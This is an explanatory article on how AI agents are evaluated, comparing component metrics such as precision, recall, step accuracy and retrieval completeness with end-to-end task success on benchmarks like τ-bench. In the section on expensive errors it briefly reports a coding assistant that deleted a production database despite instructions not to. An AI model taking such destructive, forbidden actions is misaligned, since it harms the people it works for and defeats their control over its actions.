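# Component metrics and end-to-end task success in the evaluation of AI agents

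## What do component metrics and end-to-end tests each measure?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads an instruction, calls a tool such as a database query, reads the result and picks its next action, until it submits an answer or stops. Evaluators score agents at two levels. A component metric scores one part of the work, such as whether the agent put a request in the right category or found the right document. End-to-end task success is whether the agent completed the whole task correctly, judged by its final result or by the final state of the system it worked in. An agent can do well at one level and badly at the other, which matters because component metrics take little effort to compute and often serve as proxy metrics, which stand in for the outcome people care about.

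### From instruction to grade

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task instructions and the scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control code around the model. At each step of execution, the model produces text, often including reasoning, and usually calls a tool. The tool's result or error message goes back to the model and shapes the next step. A run may take a handful of calls or thousands. The loop ends when the agent stops on its own or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. A grader, which may be code, a person or another model, then determines from the submission whether the run passed. The stored record of the whole process is called the trace.

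Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent handling the message has to classify the request as a refund rather than an exchange or a cancellation. It also has to match the customer's records, since the same person may be in the database under two email addresses. It then has to retrieve the refund policy, choose the refund tool, and call it with the right order number and payment method. At the end, the database should show one refund on the right order and no other changes.

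The kettle case follows the design of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, played by a second language model, and can reach the database only through tools. The retail version has 500 users, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change the data. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If only one of the two is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The shop's policy allows a single return or exchange per delivered order. The agent must therefore make only one change to the database, the return of the bottle, and mention both $54.04 and $41.64 in the conversation, which can otherwise vary freely.

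*τ-bench* gives the agent the policy at the start. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the agent works for a fictional bank and must search 698 documents for the rules. Some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. An average task requires 18.6 documents and about 9.5 tool calls.

### Scores for the parts

The agent sorts 100 messages, 20 of which are refund requests. It labels 25 messages as refund requests, 15 of them correctly. That makes 15 true positives (TP), 10 false positives (FP), 5 false negatives (FN) and 70 true negatives (TN).

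$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{\text{all}}=\frac{85}{100}=0.85$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}=\frac{15}{25}=0.60 \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}=\frac{15}{20}=0.75$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{0.90}{1.35}\approx 0.67$$

Precision is the share of the agent's refund labels that are correct, and recall is the share of real refund requests that it labeled as refunds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two. Accuracy is misleadingly high here because most messages are about something else. An agent that never used the refund label would still have an accuracy of 0.80.

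Matching records is a clustering problem, usually scored by counting pairs of records. *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (Barnes, 2015) uses five records, *a* to *e*, which a program has grouped as {*a*, *b*, *d*} and {*c*, *e*}. That grouping contains four pairs: *ab*, *ad*, *bd* and *ce*. If record *d* belongs to a different customer, the only true pairs are *ab* and *ce*. Pairwise precision is the share of predicted pairs that are true, 2/4. Pairwise recall is the share of true pairs that the program found, 2/2. Pairwise F1 is 0.67.

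The score ignores pairs that the program correctly kept apart because, as Barnes explains, the number of matching pairs grows roughly in line with the number of records, while the number of non-matching pairs grows with its square. Fifty records form 1,225 pairs, of which perhaps 40 join records of the same person, so a program that matched nothing would be right about 97% of them. One alternative score, as *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) defines it, counts only clusters that are exactly right. On that measure, the five-record grouping has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.40. Whichever score is used, the misplaced record *d* could still send a refund to a stranger.

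For retrieval the standard measure is recall at *k*: the number of needed documents among the first *k* results, divided by the number needed. If the refund depends on four documents and the first ten search results contain three of them, recall at 10 is 3/4, or 0.75. (Completeness at *k*, a stricter relative, would give this request no credit, because one document is missing.)

*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects several metrics for tool use. Invocation accuracy measures how accurately the agent decides when to call a tool, tool selection accuracy measures whether it chooses the right one, and a parameter F1 score measures how accurately it names the fields it fills in. Some evaluators check only that a call is well formed. That check would pass a refund call with an invented order number, so others execute the call and examine the result.

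Step accuracy takes in a whole sequence of actions. The evaluator starts from a recorded demonstration, and the score is

$$\text{step accuracy}=\frac{\text{steps where the agent's action matches the recorded one}}{\text{all recorded steps}}$$

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes a procedure for phone apps in which the evaluator steps through a recorded demonstration, and the model predicts the next action at each step from the history up to that point. Suppose a refund demonstration has five steps: look up the customer, open the order, read the policy, ask for confirmation, and issue the refund. At step two the agent predicts reading the policy, which is harmless but counts as a miss because the recorded action is opening the order. The evaluator then continues from the recording, with the order already open, so the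 agent's prediction of reading the policy at step three counts as a match. If the other three predictions also match, the score is 4/5, or 0.80, even though the agent never executed the run.

Step accuracy also depends on how it is averaged. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) distinguishes averaging over all steps from averaging within each task and then over tasks. If an agent matches 2 of 2 steps in a short task and 4 of 8 in a long one, the first method gives 0.60 and the second 0.75. Step accuracy can be well below task success. *BacktrackAgent* (2025), a paper on agents that operate a screen, gives an example with three tasks and 10 steps in total. The agent's actions land on the recorded part of the screen in 7 of the 10 steps, but all three tasks succeed because each run passed through the essential pages and performed the required operations.

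### Scores for the whole task

An end-to-end test ignores most of this and looks at the result. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, draws the line neatly in an engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*: an agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *τ-bench* turns the idea into a product of two checks,

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

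where the first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one and the second is 1 if the agent told the customer everything necessary. Either failure makes the score zero.

An all-or-nothing score is the same whether an agent fails at the first step or the last. Anthropic therefore recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, and gives the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. If a task has five equally weighted parts, an agent that completes all but the last would earn 4/5. Partial credit is useful to a developer, but its average can mislead because a mean of 0.80 over ten customers could come from eight finished refunds and two total failures, or from ten attempts that completed everything except the refund.

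Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators repeat each task. Two similarly named metrics are commonly used to summarize the results. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a developer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. Pass^*k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced for work such as customer service, is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. For an agent that succeeds on 75% of independent attempts at a task, pass@*k* is $1-0.25^k$ and pass^*k* is $0.75^k$.

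| Attempts (*k*) | pass@*k* | pass^*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 42.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 23.7% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.6% |

In practice nobody knows the true 75%. The evaluator runs a task *n* times, counts *c* successes, and asks what share of the possible selections of *k* runs would contain a success, or would contain nothing else:

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right] \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

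$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ is the average over tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used the left-hand estimator with 200 samples per problem. With six successes in eight runs and *k* = 3, pass^3 is 20/56, about 0.36. Pass@3 is 1 because only two runs failed, so any three runs include at least one success.

Averaged over tasks, pass^*k* can distinguish between agents that have the same success rate but differ in how consistently they handle each task. One agent might always refund card payments correctly and always botch gift cards, while another has a 50% chance of getting any given refund right. If half the tasks involve card payments and half involve gift cards, both agents succeed on 50% of attempts, but pass^4 is 50% for the first and about 6% for the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this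 difference directly with outcome consistency, the average over tasks of $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the success rate on one task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.

Real agents fall in between. On Shi and colleagues' banking tasks, the best success rate on a single attempt was 25.5%, and no configuration exceeded 13.4% on pass^4. If every task had been equally hard, four successes in a row would have happened less than 1% of the time, so the agents must have been fairly dependable on some tasks and hardly able to do many others. The best single-attempt score has since doubled to 51.3%, achieved by Qwen3.8 Max on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a live leaderboard for the same domain.

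### What a score can stand for

Researchers in language processing debated how to evaluate components and whole systems long before there were AI agents. Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993), in *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, distinguish intrinsic criteria, which concern a system's own objective, from extrinsic criteria, which concern its function in the larger set-up around it. A workshop summary of a later talk by Spärck Jones, *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, quotes their example of machine translation, where the quality of the translated text is intrinsic and the ease with which human editors can correct it is extrinsic. If the system is defined to include the editors, the speed of producing the final text becomes intrinsic. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, describe a practical extrinsic test, which is to run the whole application with and without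 the component, or with another in its place, and compare the results. Spärck Jones, in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, saw a trade-off in which end-to-end evaluation is the least problematic but the least analytic, while component evaluation is the most problematic and the most analytic.

An end-to-end score can also mislead. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, defines two conditions that a benchmark should meet. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve its tasks if and only if it has the ability under test. A refund task lacks task validity if the refund tool is broken, or if an agent can pass without consulting the policy it was supposed to apply. A benchmark has outcome validity if its grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. A grader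 that looks for a refund on the order but doesn't check the amount lacks outcome validity. The *τ-bench* paper acknowledges a gap of this kind, in which an agent might issue a return without asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires and still earn full marks.

The third is external validity, which Kirgis and colleagues take from classical measurement theory. It is the extent to which the ability an agent shows on a benchmark carries over to real use, where customers misremember order numbers and change their minds. A validity gap is the difference between what a score measures and what its readers take it to show.

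### Why evaluators measure parts at all

One reason to use component metrics is that end-to-end tests can be expensive. The leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* lists the cost of running 2025 models once through that benchmark's 50 tasks. Among the leading entries, the cost ranged from $11.36 for o4-mini High to $180.49 for Claude Opus 4.1. Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight passes, or more than $1,400 at the upper price, for one version of one agent. A team that changes its prompts often will not pay that after every change, but it can label a few hundred customer messages once and reuse them to test a component.

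Component tests are also quick, because a model can predict every step of a recorded demonstration in parallel. In a live run, each step has to wait for the previous one and for the customer's reply. Component tests are also easier to repeat because their inputs are fixed, although the model's answers may still vary. In *τ-bench*, by contrast, the simulated customer phrases things differently on each run. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found pervasive problems in reproducing full agent evaluations on two popular benchmarks, WebArena for web tasks and HumanEval for code, with errors that inflated accuracy.

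The best reason to use component metrics is probably to diagnose failures. A failed refund looks the same in the database whether the agent misread the message or never found the policy. Mohammadi and colleagues note the complaint that success rates give little insight into failures, especially when most models score low. Separate scores for sorting, matching and retrieval at least give evaluators some idea of where to look, but to learn how much a repair would help, they have to change the task itself. Shi and colleagues did this by giving their banking agents exactly the documents each task required, which ruled out search as a cause of failure. The best single-attempt success rate rose from 25.5% to 39.7%, with a different model in the lead, but that model still failed about six attempts in ten.

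## Why can good component scores go with failed tasks?

Shi and colleagues' banking agents could misread a rule, choose the wrong tool or stop too early even when they had the right documents, and one such error can be enough to fail a task. A component score is an average over steps, messages or records, but task success also depends on whether the errors occur in the same run, whether the agent repairs them, and which customers they affect.

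### Errors compound

Suppose the refund takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If every step has to be right and the steps are independent, the probability of success is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

The same reasoning gives the longest task an agent can finish at a given success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive it as

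$$L=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy per step, $s$ is the success rate and $L$ is the number of steps. For an even chance of success, the limit is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A gain from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a chart of step accuracy, yet it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next, and that the agent never corrects itself. If errors aren't independent, an agent with 95% step accuracy over ten steps can have a success rate anywhere from 50% to 95%. The rate is 95% if the agent misunderstands one customer in twenty so badly that all ten steps go wrong, and makes no errors with the rest. It is 50% if no run contains more than one error, because ten steps with a 5% error rate average half an error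 per run, so half the runs fail. Independent errors give a success rate of 60%, near the bottom of that range.

Agents succeed more often when they can recover from errors. If an agent makes errors at a rate of 5% per step but notices and undoes half of them in time, its lasting error rate is 2.5%, and its success rate over ten independent steps rises from 60% to 78%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models longer runs, using illustrative numbers. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of clearing the error, about 60% survive.

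The paper also examines 95 real failed runs, using Claude to annotate the transcripts. In 72% of the runs, there was evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failures, it leaves out every run that an agent rescued and can't show how often agents recover.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the independence assumption directly. In this benchmark, agents carry out jobs by calling simulated business software, and they are tested on chains of up to 20 subtasks and on each subtask alone. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If the outcomes of subtasks were independent, it would have passed about 35% of the 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Wan and colleagues also compared predicted and actual results across all 19 models, using the nine longest chains that remained after they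 excluded two suspect families of tasks. The predicted pass rate was 41.4%, and the actual rate was 74.4%.

Part of the gap comes from the grading. Wan and colleagues check only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depends on, so an error in any other subtask may not affect the grade. Successful runs on these chains had a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask, so a 20-subtask chain does not require 20 separate steps. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to correlation, since a model that handles the early part of a simulated system tends to handle the later part too. The failures were concentrated in two of the nine chains. Of 219 failed runs, 169 left the system in the right state and got only the final answer wrong, and 167 of those came from these two chains. How much of the gap is due to grading and how much to correlation remains unknown.

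*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports departures from the simple formula in both directions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of work on agent failures, argues that long runs stay free of errors less often than they would if the risk of error were constant, because agents seldom detect and undo an early mistake. This is compatible with Wan and colleagues' result, because a run with errors can still end in a completed task. The simple formula sometimes does well. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which draws on 10,664 runs, a curve that falls by a constant fraction with each added step fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

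A curve of that shape suggests a half-life, which Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He measured task length by the time a human needs. If the risk of failure per human-minute is constant, the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord now thinks the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao thinks a curve of success against length cannot show whether it does, because tasks differ in difficulty.

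Suppose an agent is 99% accurate per step on half of its tasks and 80% accurate on the other half. Its average success rate is 51% on ten-step tasks and 41% on twenty-step tasks. If every task had the same constant risk per step, a 51% success rate at ten steps would imply 26% at twenty. The actual rate is higher because the agent fails most of the hard tasks within the first ten steps, so the runs still succeeding after that are mostly easy tasks. This can make the agent seem less likely to fail as it goes along, even though the risk per step stays constant within each task.

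Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If the risk within a task is constant, the chance that two ten-step runs of the same task both succeed should equal the chance that one twenty-step run succeeds, which is 41% in this example. If the risk rises within a task, both short runs should succeed more often than the long run does. Zhao applied the idea to data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For the five frontier models in the older of two releases, the results were evidence against a constant or falling risk, under assumptions that the data could not verify. In the newer release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. It seems best to treat $0.95^{10}$ as a baseline and to measure whole-task success wherever the answer matters.

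### Averages hide expensive errors

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose the shop's agent sorts 1,000 messages, of which 20 are cancellation requests. It sends all 20 to the returns team and sorts the other 980 correctly. Its accuracy is 98%, but none of the customers who wanted to cancel were able to.

Recall for each category would reveal the problem, because recall on cancellations is zero. The average of those recalls would show it less clearly, at 80% with the other four categories perfect. That average also weights all categories equally, though they are rarely equally important. Suppose a missed cancellation means shipping an order that the customer will send back, at a cost of \$60, while a misrouted question about delivery times wastes \$1 of somebody's time. The agent with 98% accuracy then costs the shop \$1,200, while an agent whose only errors are 40 misrouted delivery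 questions costs \$40, despite its lower accuracy of 96%.

End-to-end success rates have the same weakness. Rabanser and colleagues point out that average accuracy does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted file. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. To compute their own safety score, they multiply the share of tasks in which the agent broke a listed constraint, such as not exposing personal data, by the average severity of those violations (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium, 1 for high) and subtract the product from 1. An agent that does serious damage in 1% of its tasks would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard limit.

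### One wrong merge

Record matching can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the shop has 500 customers with two records each, and the matching program's only mistake is to merge two customers, Ana Ruiz and Anna Ruiz, into one. Their four records form six pairs, of which only two are true. The other 498 customers have one true pair each, so the program predicts 504 pairs, including all 500 true ones.

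$$\text{precision}=\frac{500}{504}\approx 0.992 \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{500}{500}=1 \qquad F_1=\frac{1000}{1004}\approx 0.996$$

Ana now asks the agent to close her account. The agent looks her up, finds four records, and may close Anna's account instead of Ana's, or close both. Every later step can be correct given what the database shows.

A stricter score hardly helps. Counting only exactly correct groups still gives an F1 of 0.997, because 498 of the program's 499 groups are right and it has found 498 of the 500 customers. Barnes warns that pairwise scores can be too optimistic, since wrongly joining two customers who have one record each barely changes them, whereas splitting or joining large groups changes them a lot. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) illustrates this with 100 records, which make 4,950 pairs in a single group but only 50 pairs in 50 groups of two. The paper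 proposes comparing each record with one reference record per group, which removes the bias toward large groups because a misplaced record counts as one error in a group of any size. This score still ignores consequences, so a merge that sends Anna a second newsletter counts the same as a merge that closes her account.

A false match can also create others, because many matching programs assume that if record A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A single false match between one of Ana's records and one of Anna's is therefore enough to create all four false pairs. In *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026), this chaining lowered pairwise F1 from 0.889 to 0.771 on a dataset of geographic settlements, because it joined similar but distinct places. Comparing a few representative records from both groups before merging, and blocking the merge if any pair failed, raised F1 to 0.972. All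 the methods scored 1.0 on a small, clean dataset of restaurants, so a team that tested only on such data would have missed the problem.

### The agent's own actions lead it off the map

A test set of recorded steps contains only the situations that the person who made the recording encountered. Suppose the agent opens the wrong order at step two. Every screen it sees from then on concerns the wrong order, and a competent clerk's recording has no such screens. Evaluators who measure only step accuracy therefore don't find out what the agent would have done next.

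*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how errors can compound in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. If the program errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert encounters, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ errors on average over $T$ steps, because an early error can take it into unfamiliar situations where it errs at every remaining step. If it stayed in the expert's situations, it would average $T\epsilon$ errors. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, the limit is one error instead of 0.1 for a ten-step task, and 25 instead of 0.5 for a fifty-step task.

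This is a worst case, and the actual cost again depends on whether the agent can recover. Suppose the evaluator measures $\epsilon$ in the situations the agent itself reaches, and a single mistake there adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Then the extra cost over the whole task is at most $uT\epsilon$. The value of $u$ is small if the mistake is opening the wrong order, since the agent can go back, but large if it is sending money to the wrong card. Ross and colleagues' solution was to let the agent act, have the expert label the situations it reached, and train it on those too. An evaluator can build a test set in the same way.

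Another problem for language models is that their own earlier mistakes stay in the text they read. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

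To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. Larger models were also affected, but models that reasoned before answering were not. Leading agents now generally reason, so this effect may matter less than it did in 2025.

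Errors still seem to cluster in realistic tasks. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analyzed about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 of 2,286 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. For each task, Lee took the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs as the standard set. A call to a tool outside that set raised the probability that the next call would also be outside it by 22.7 percentage points. The gap between successful and failed runs opened late and was not detectable at the halfway point. Lee interprets this as drift, in which each stray call makes the next more likely. An unexpected tool result may also sometimes cause several unusual calls in a row. Some unusual calls may be sensible, which is a problem for any metric that compares an agent's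 behavior with a standard sequence of steps.

### Several right actions, one credited

A clerk can find an order by searching for an email address or an order number. If the recording shows a search by email address, an agent that searches by order number gets no credit for that step. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to operate websites and phone apps, calls this partial verifiability. An action that matches the recording is known to be valid, but one that differs from it may also be valid.

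The missing credit matters because it doesn't lower every agent's score by the same amount. An example from Yang and colleagues, restated here for the shop, shows this. An agent has one decision to make. It searches by email, the recorded action, 20% of the time. It searches by order number, which works equally well, 70% of the time, and it does something that ruins the task the remaining 10% of the time. After more training, the figures are 40%, 10% and 50%. The agent's matching score has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, while its success rate has fallen from 90% to 50%.

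### A bound on task success

Yang and colleagues combine several of these mechanisms in one inequality:

$$J\;\ge\;1-H\cdot C\cdot(1-M-\eta)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $J$ | the probability that the agent completes the task when it acts for itself |
| $H$ | the maximum number of steps |
| $s$ | a state: the instruction, the history so far and what the agent can see |
| $\pi(a\mid s)$ | the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ |
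| $\tilde a(s)$ | the recorded action in state $s$ |
| $\mathcal A^*(s)$ | all valid actions in state $s$, meaning those that correctly advance the task |
| $d_\mu(s)$ | how often state $s$ occurs in the recordings, with all steps pooled |
| $d_{\pi,t}(s)$ | how often the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ of a live run |
| $M$ | the probability that the agent takes the recorded action, averaged over recorded states |
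| $\eta$ | the probability that it takes a valid action other than the recorded one, averaged over the same states |
| $C$ | the largest value of $d_{\pi,t}(s)/d_\mu(s)$ over all steps and states |

Evaluators report $M$ as step accuracy. $C$ measures how far the agent strays from the recordings. If $C$ is 3, then at some step the agent reaches some state three times as often as that state occurs in the recordings.

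The proof requires that the recorded action is always valid, that every failed run contains at least one invalid action, and that the agent never reaches a state that is absent from the recordings. If a failed run must contain an invalid action, the probability of failure cannot exceed the probability of an invalid action at step 1, plus the probability at step 2, and so on:

$$1-J\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Pr(\text{invalid action at step }t)$$

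Each term is the agent's rate of invalid actions, averaged over the states it reaches at that step. No state is more than $C$ times as common there as in the recordings, so the average is at most $C$ times the average over recorded states. In those states the agent takes the recorded action with probability $M$ and some other valid action with probability $\eta$, which leaves $1-M-\eta$ for invalid actions:

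$$\Pr(\text{invalid action at step }t)\;\le\;C\,(1-M-\eta)$$

Adding this up over $H$ steps gives the inequality. For a task of ten steps, it guarantees the following success rates.

| $M$ | $\eta$ | Invalid actions | Guarantee if $C=1$ | Guarantee if $C=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 5% | 50% | none |
| 0.80 | 0.19 | 1% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 0 | 20% | none | none |

The agent that matches the recording 80% of the time can have a much better guarantee than the one that matches it 95% of the time, if nearly all of the first agent's deviations are valid. The table shows "none" where the formula gives zero or a negative number. For $M=0.95$ and $C=3$, it gives $1-10\times3\times0.05=-0.5$, a lower bound that every agent meets regardless of how well it performs.

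These are lower bounds, not predictions. The 50% bound for $M=0.95$ is reached in the earlier case, where no run has more than one error and every error is fatal. If the steps were independent, the same agent would succeed 60% of the time, and if it could undo its mistakes, it might succeed nearly always. The inequality therefore shows only that we can't use $M$ alone to rule out that the agent with $M=0.80$ is better.

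In practice the guarantee is usually weaker than the table suggests, because $C=1$ is an idealization. Suppose that every recording goes through the same ten screens in order. Each screen makes up a tenth of the pooled recordings. An agent that copies the clerk perfectly is on the opening screen at step 1 with certainty, which is ten times as often, so $C$ is 10 for an agent that never strays at all. With $C=10$, even a 1% rate of invalid actions guarantees nothing. (Pooling the agent's states over the whole run before comparing them with the recordings would avoid this, and essentially the same proof would work.)

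$\eta$ is a bigger obstacle because the recordings don't contain it. An evaluator who knows only that $M$ is 0.80 cannot tell the second row of the table from the third. To estimate $\eta$, someone has to judge which unrecorded actions were valid, and that removes much of the saving that made the metric attractive.

The assumptions can fail too. If the refund service goes down, a run fails without any invalid action. An agent might also reread the policy until it runs out of steps, although each reading looks reasonable by itself. And if the agent reaches even one state missing from the recordings, $C$ is no longer finite and the guarantee disappears. The inequality is more useful for explaining when step accuracy misleads than for certifying an agent.

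### When the score becomes the target

A component metric may become less informative once developers use it to train agents or to choose between them. This is Goodhart's law, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces to Goodhart's observation that regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when policymakers relied on them for control. Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Training on $M$ rewards an agent for moving probability onto the recorded action, even when that takes probability away from equally good actions, and Yang and colleagues warn that the agent may lose alternatives it needs to recover from mistakes. Selection can have a similar effect. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA, a method for automatically improving agents, produced strong gains on the tasks used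 for tuning but weak or negative transfer to new ones. Not every proxy becomes unreliable when optimized, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, and Yang and colleagues found that $M$ tracked live success better when they limited how far training could move the agent from its starting point. Still, a correlation measured before optimization is weak evidence about the optimized agent.

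## Do classification, clustering and retrieval scores predict task success?

There is more evidence on retrieval than on classification or clustering, because several recent studies scored a search component and then ran the agent that depended on it. An agent with access to thousands of tools can't read all their descriptions at once, so a retriever first picks the few that look relevant to the request. If a customer asks for a refund and the retriever leaves out the refund tool, the agent can't issue the refund.

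### Finding the tools

In *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) built ToolRet, a benchmark of 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools taken from more than 30 existing datasets. Every retriever they tested had a recall at 10 below 52% when given only the request. To measure how much poor retrieval lowers an agent's task success, they used ToolBench, an older benchmark that supplies about ten suitable tools with each task, and replaced those tools with ones found by a retriever. With tools from the retriever bge-large, GPT-3.5 passed 50.6% of the tasks in one part of ToolBench (G1), 11.4 percentage points less than with the supplied tools.

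The paper also plots pass rates against retrieval scores for several retrievers, before and after the retrievers were trained on more than 200,000 examples of tool search. The retrieval score is NDCG at 10, which gives more credit when a needed tool is near the top of the list. Training improved every retriever's score, and the pass rates of both GPT-3.5 and ToolLlama, a model trained to use tools, rose by a reported 10% to 20%.

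In this study, better retrieval went with more completed tasks, though part of the relation may come from the grading. The paper describes ToolBench's pass rate as checking whether the model successfully calls the target tools to complete the task, and a model can't call a tool it never received. The agents also got only one search, at the start, whereas many newer agents can search again when something is missing.

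Recall at *k* can be high even when the search results lack a tool the agent needs. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find an issue in Linear, a project tracker, and then edit it. If the search returns the edit tool but not the find tool, recall at 10 is 50%, yet the agent fails. This search would score zero on completeness at *k*, the share of requests for which the first *k* results include every needed tool. In the toolkits the paper examines, 504 of 1,181 tools need an identifier that only an earlier call can produce.

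The two measures can be far apart. Suppose every request needs $n$ tools and average recall is $R$. An incomplete request is missing at least one of its $n$ tools and at most all of them, so completeness $C$ must lie in the range

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-n(1-R)\bigr)\;\le\;C\;\le\;R$$

With four tools per request and a recall of 0.75, completeness could be anywhere from 0 to 0.75. It is 0 if the retriever misses one tool for every request, and 0.75 if it finds all four tools for three quarters of the requests and none for the rest.

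Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, measured the gap on ToolRet. About 55% of its requests need a single tool, so recall and completeness are the same for them. On those requests, five retrievers had a completeness at 10 of 58% to 67%. On requests that needed four or more tools, it was 8% to 17%, though recall at 10 on all the multi-tool requests was 53% to 61% for four of the five retrievers. The retrievers' ranking also changed with the number of tools needed. The general-purpose bge-base beat COLT, which was trained on tool data, by 67.2% to 64.2% on single-tool requests, but lost by 42.6% to 52.5% on requests that needed two. An evaluator who tested only single-tool requests would have picked the worse of the two for a job like the refund.

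Zhang then compared completeness with task success in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted 60 tasks twice, once with exactly the tools each task required and once with the 16 tools that COLT ranked highest. In each attempt, it could call only the tools it was given.

| COLT's top 16 tools | Tasks | Passed with those 16 | Passed with exactly the required tools |
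|---|---|---|---|
| Included every required tool | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Missed at least one | 39 | 2 | 26 |

Completeness correctly predicted the outcome of 58 of the 60 tasks. Recall would have been much too optimistic. On the full set of 345 requests, COLT's recall at 16 was 70% and its completeness was 33%, while the agent passed 38% of the sampled tasks. The 39 tasks with missing tools were somewhat harder than the others. When given the right tools, the agent passed 26 of them (67%), compared with 95% of the others. But it passed only 2 of the 39 without the right tools, so difficulty explains a minority of the failures. Completeness had the strongest relation to task success of any component score in these studies, although this result rests on one model and 60 tasks.

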